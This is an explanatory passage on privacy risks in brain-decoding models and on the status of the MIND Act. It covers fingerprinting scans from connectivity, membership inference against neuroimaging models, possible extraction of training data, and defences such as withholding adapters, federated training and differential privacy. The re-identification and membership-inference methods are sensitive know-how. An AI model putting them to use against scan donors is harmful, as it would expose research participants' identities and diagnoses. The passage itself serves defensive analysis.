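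The MIND Act was still a bill in autumn 2026. PolicySoup's *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview* says it was introduced on 29 September 2025 and lists it as being with the Senate's commerce committee. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counts 49 federal privacy proposals up to September 2026, of which two had become law, one on harmful online content and one on homebuyers' data. If Congress passed the MIND Act, it would stop federal agencies from using neurotechnology in ways that break new guidance, but it would not directly restrict private companies. The deadlines for the study, the guidance and the ban add up to about two years and eight months.

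## Can a population model expose the people whose scans trained it?

A laboratory needs no training data from Ines to use a population decoder on her, but only because other people supplied that data. Pooling therefore moves part of the privacy risk from her to them. If Jonas is one of those people, his scans stay in an archive that other laboratories can use, and every decoder trained on them may retain information about him.

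### Old scans and new uses

Jonas agreed to the study he took part in, and perhaps also to "future research" in general. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* that a technical limit once restricted the uses of data collected under such broad consent. A model needed labelled examples of whatever it was meant to detect, so recordings of seizures mostly went into seizure detectors. Self-supervised pre-training needs no labels, so the same recordings can now help train a model whose uses nobody has decided yet.

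Their main example is a collection of EEG recordings from more than 14,000 patients at Temple University Hospital. Developers have trained several foundation models on it, and the neurotechnology company Emotiv combined it with its own data. Similarly, Huo and colleagues used resting fMRI scans from UK Biobank, a health study, to help train a decoder of what other people see.

Hanley and colleagues also describe how a surveillance firm could download an openly released model and adapt it to monitor employees' stress or attention. The people scanned couldn't have foreseen this use, and deleting their scans from the archive wouldn't change models already trained on them. The researchers advise developers to follow the strictest consent terms among the datasets they combine, and to leave out old datasets whose terms were written without such models in mind, unless they have new permission or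 a strong justification. Leaving out data could reduce accuracy, because decoders work better on new people when they are trained on more people.

### Recognising a person from a scan

Archives remove names before they share scans, but brain activity can still identify people. Connectivity fingerprinting uses functional connectivity, the correlations between the signals of different brain regions. With 360 regions, each scan becomes a list of 360 × 359 / 2 = 64,620 correlations, one for each pair of regions. A researcher identifies an unnamed scan by comparing its list with those from named scans and picking the most similar.

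In the best-known test, from 2015, Finn and colleagues identified people from resting scans with up to 95% accuracy in a group of 126, according to *Spine-prints*. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy depends on how long the scans are, how far apart they are taken and the person's health. *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan* reports that the method worked in 483 people aged 18 to 89, though less well in middle age.

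Removing the most revealing connections would not make a scan anonymous. In *High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome*, Byrge and Kennedy (2019) analysed about 3,300 scans from the Human Connectome Project. They found that as few as 40 of the 64,620 connections were enough to identify someone, and that no particular connection or network was necessary. In *Constructing Compact Signatures for Individual Fingerprinting of Brain Connectomes*, Ravindra, Drineas and Grama (2021) also matched people between sets of scans using a very small part of the data.

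Someone can use fingerprinting to identify Jonas's scan only if they have another scan already labeled with his name. If their collection doesn't include him, the most similar scan in it belongs to someone else.

*Decoding individual identity from brain activity elicited in imagining common experiences* (Anderson, McDermott and colleagues, 2020) linked scans to people without using an earlier scan of them. The researchers asked 26 people, with an average age of 73, to imagine 20 common situations such as a wedding or a restaurant, describe each in a sentence, and rate it on 20 qualities, including how much movement and emotion it involved. From these answers, the researchers worked out which situations were most alike for each person. For example, someone who danced while doing housework would describe "dancing" and "housework" in similar ways. The participants then imagined the same situations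 in the scanner, and the researchers checked whether their brain activity showed the same similarities.

For each of the 325 possible pairs of people, the researchers tested whether the two scans fitted their owners' descriptions better than they fitted the same descriptions swapped. The correct pairing fitted better about 75% of the time, with chance at 50%. Picking one person out of 26 is much harder. Even if 75% were also the accuracy for comparing one scan with two descriptions, about six of the other 25 people's descriptions would fit Jonas's scan better than his own. The result does suggest that a written account of someone's memories could help to identify their scan, although a diary would rarely cover the exact scenes the person imagined in the scanner.

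### Identity and content in the same recording

Yin, Li and Ding (2025), in *iMIND*, trained one network to recognise both the person and the objects in the picture. They used all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The network turns each part of a scan into a list of 768 numbers, f, and rotates it with an orthogonal matrix B:

z = B'f.

It then uses 700 of the rotated numbers to recognise objects and the other 68 to recognise the person. On held-out scans, it identified the right person 99.9% of the time, compared with about 12.5% by chance. A linear classifier applied directly to the voxels scored 28.3%.

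Some of this success may not come from brain activity. The eight people had between 12,682 and 17,907 voxels each. To make each person's list of voxels the same length, the researchers repeated voxels from the start of the list at its end. A network could recognise a person from where the repetition begins. A linear classifier can't easily detect repetition, which may partly explain its low score.

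The orthogonal matrix guarantees only that the person numbers and the object numbers lie along different axes. Yin and colleagues argue that it guarantees a perfect separation between person and object, but numbers on different axes can still carry information about the same thing. Height and weight, for example, lie along different axes on a chart, yet each helps to predict a person's sex. The 700 object numbers may therefore still identify the person. Testing this would require training a classifier on them.

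### Three kinds of exposure

Someone could identify whose scan has been shared, find out that a person's data helped train a model, or recover that data from the model. The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others.

| Exposure | What an attacker needs | Shown with fMRI? | Shown elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a shared scan | Usually another scan of the person, with a name | Yes | Scans of brain anatomy, and numbers computed from them |
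| Learning that a person was in the training set | A scan of the person, and the model or its outputs | Not for brain foundation models | Models that estimate age from brain scans, and EEG classifiers |
| Recovering a person's data from a model | The model, and a way to prompt it | Unknown | Language models, including some trained on medical data |

Laboratories can't prevent the first exposure just by sharing numbers computed from a scan instead of the scan itself. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings of anatomical scans with five existing networks, none of them trained to recognise people. For each scan, they then found the other scan with the most similar embedding. With the most revealing network, that scan came from the same person 92% of the time in a dataset of 150 people and 99% of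 the time in one of 69. With the least revealing network, the figures were 14% and 78%.

However, the network that best hid people's identity was worse at hiding their sex. A classifier predicted sex from its embeddings with 86% and 89% accuracy, compared with 68% and 69% for the network that revealed identity most. A developer who tests only whether embeddings identify people could therefore miss other personal information in them.

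The second exposure is membership inference, in which an attacker infers whether a person's scan was in the training data. It relies on models often doing better on the data they were trained on. Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging*, using networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. If such a network is typically wrong by four years but by only a month for Jonas, his scan is more likely to have been in the training data. The attack worked even when the attacker could see only the network's predictions, though it required some leaked scans similar to the training data.

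An attacker who already has Jonas's scan may still learn something sensitive, because being in an Alzheimer's or epilepsy dataset can reveal a diagnosis. Hanley and colleagues ask whether a company that trained a model on both an epilepsy archive and its own customers' recordings could find out which customers had been in the epilepsy study.

Image decoders may be vulnerable too. Kong and colleagues' film decoder ranked the right frame first 82% of the time for source people and 45% for new people. Anyone with a recording of Jonas watching those films could run the decoder on 100 frames and check whether his score was closer to 82% or 45%. This might work less well with a new recording, because the 82% comes from the same scanning sessions as the training data. If a decoder comes with a separate adapter for each source person, an attacker could also try Jonas's scan with each one to see whether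 any works unusually well.

Recovering training data from a model would be the most serious exposure. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, and researchers have extracted medical data from them. Hanley and colleagues expect brain foundation models to memorise some data too, but say nobody knows whether users could extract it. They raise the possibility of entering a distinctive fragment of someone's recording to see whether the model completes it. Networks trained to fill in hidden parts of scans seem the most natural targets for this.

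Some models reveal something about the people whose scans trained them, even without an attack. Beliy and colleagues' encoding model, for example, predicts how each of those people's voxels would respond to a picture. Anyone with this model and Jonas's voxel embeddings could study how his brain might respond to pictures he never saw, but couldn't use it to find out what he was thinking on a particular day.

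### Holding back scans and adapters

One of the simplest safeguards is to release the shared network without the source people's adapters. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a rough estimate of the cost in *StableMind*. Their decoder adapts to a new person with one hour of scans and no access to the source people's scans, but it does keep their adapters. It passes Ines's voxels through her own adapter and all seven source adapters, then combines the results as

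R = 0.9 × R(Ines) + 0.1 × R(source),

where R(source) is the average output of the source adapters. Her voxels don't correspond to theirs, so the decoder simply cuts or pads her list to the right length for each one.

For one test person, leaving out this step lowered retrieval accuracy from 95.1% to 94.6% in one direction and from 93.0% to 92.6% in the other. A developer could therefore withhold the adapters with almost no loss of accuracy, and has good reason to, because they contain personal patterns. When Guo and colleagues passed one person's scans through different people's adapters, the results lay in clearly different parts of the shared space.

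Adapting without the source scans also seems to reduce accuracy very little. Averaged over four people, StableMind picked the right photograph out of 300 either 81.7% or 84.0% of the time, depending on whether the paper swapped its retrieval labels. *Duala*'s decoder, which uses information about the source people's data during adaptation, does about as well. With source-free adaptation, a hospital can adapt the decoder to Ines without receiving Jonas's scans. The laboratory that trained the original decoder still needs them, and the shared network may have memorised some of their contents.

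Developers can also keep the whole model on their own servers and let others send it scans. Hanley and colleagues recommend such controlled access when the risks are unclear. It doesn't reduce accuracy, but it makes independent testing harder and doesn't stop attacks that need only the model's predictions.

### Federated training and differential privacy

In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own scans and sends only the updated weights to a central server. The server combines them and sends the result back for another round. *Multi-site fMRI Analysis Using Privacy-preserving Federated Learning and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2020) applies this to resting scans from several sites, and *FedMinds* (2024) applies it to image decoding. *BrainGuard* (2025) also aims to protect privacy when several people's scans train an image decoder.

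In principle, federated training can be as accurate as pooling the scans. If the hospitals exchange updates after every training step, the weighted average is the same update as training on the pooled scans would give. Exchanging updates that often is slow, so hospitals usually train for many steps between exchanges. Their copies of the model then diverge, especially if their patients or scanners differ, which can reduce accuracy.

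Gupta and colleagues showed that membership attacks also work on models trained with federated learning, which *FedMinds* describes as "naturally privacy-preserving". Weights can reveal information about scans that never left the hospital. The risk is probably greatest when a site has only one volunteer, because its update then depends entirely on that person.

Differential privacy limits how much the weights can reveal about anyone. Suppose two training groups are identical except that one contains Jonas and the other contains someone else in his place. Training is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of groups and every set of possible models M,

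P(M | Jonas) ≤ e^ε × P(M | replacement),

and the same holds with the groups exchanged. An attacker who initially considers both groups equally likely can never become more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain that Jonas took part. This limit is 73% for ε = 1, but 99% for ε = 5.

Developers achieve this by limiting each person's influence and adding random noise. In the toy model, the noise adds much more error when the group is small. Suppose the laboratory averages one weight over N people and restricts each person's value to a range six units wide. Replacing Jonas can then change the average by at most 6/N, and a standard kind of noise that gives ε = 1 has variance 2(6/N)². With seven source people, the noise adds about 1.5 to the expected squared error for a new person, raising it from 1.21 to about 2.7. With 167 people, it adds only 0.003. Real decoders have millions of weights that must share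 the same privacy limit, so each weight needs much more noise.

The guarantee also has to cover everything a person contributed. Someone in the Natural Scenes Dataset may have given 30,000 responses to photographs, and noise that hides any one response may not hide the person. Differential privacy is little use for Jonas's own adapter, because the adapter depends on his scans alone and enough noise to hide him would make it useless.

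### Why mixed clusters do not prove that identity is gone

Training a decoder to hide identity can improve its accuracy on new people, because features peculiar to the people it was trained on are of little use for decoding anyone else. When Wang and colleagues trained ZEBRA's features so that a second network could not tell the training participants apart, two-way identification accuracy for one new person rose from 63.2% to 66.8%, before they added the other parts of their method.

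Training a model to recognise the people in its training group may improve decoding for those people. Without that training, iMIND's object-recognition score fell 11 points from 78 out of 100. This version of the network also received the photograph itself, so the result is weak evidence about decoding from scans alone.

Wang and colleagues plotted ZEBRA's shared features in two dimensions, saw that points from different people were thoroughly mixed, and concluded that the features no longer depended on the person. They made the plots with t-SNE and UMAP, which reduce each long list of numbers to two numbers while trying to keep similar scans close together. This reduction can hide a small but perfectly reliable sign of identity.

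Suppose each scan gives 1,000 numbers. The first is always 1 for Jonas and −1 for another source person, while the other 999 vary independently from scan to scan, following a bell curve with variance 1. The squared distance averages 1,998 between two of Jonas's scans and 2,002 between one of his and one of the other person's. These distances have a standard deviation of about 89, so a plot based on them would show the two people mixed together, but a classifier that used only the first number would be right every time.

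iMIND provides a real example. When Yin and colleagues grouped scans by distance, the groups matched the right people only 18% to 23% of the time, while their network scored 99.9% on the same scans. Even if the network relied on the repeated voxels, the identifying information was there and the simpler method missed most of it.

Fooling the second network during training isn't enough either, because a new network might find signs of identity that it missed. A better test would freeze ZEBRA's features, train several new classifiers to recognise the seven source people, and score them on held-out scans. Accuracy near 14%, the chance level, would be good evidence that identity was hard to recover. Researchers should also try to match scans from people outside the training group, as Bajar and colleagues did, because features that conceal identity within the group might still link two scans of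 someone outside it.
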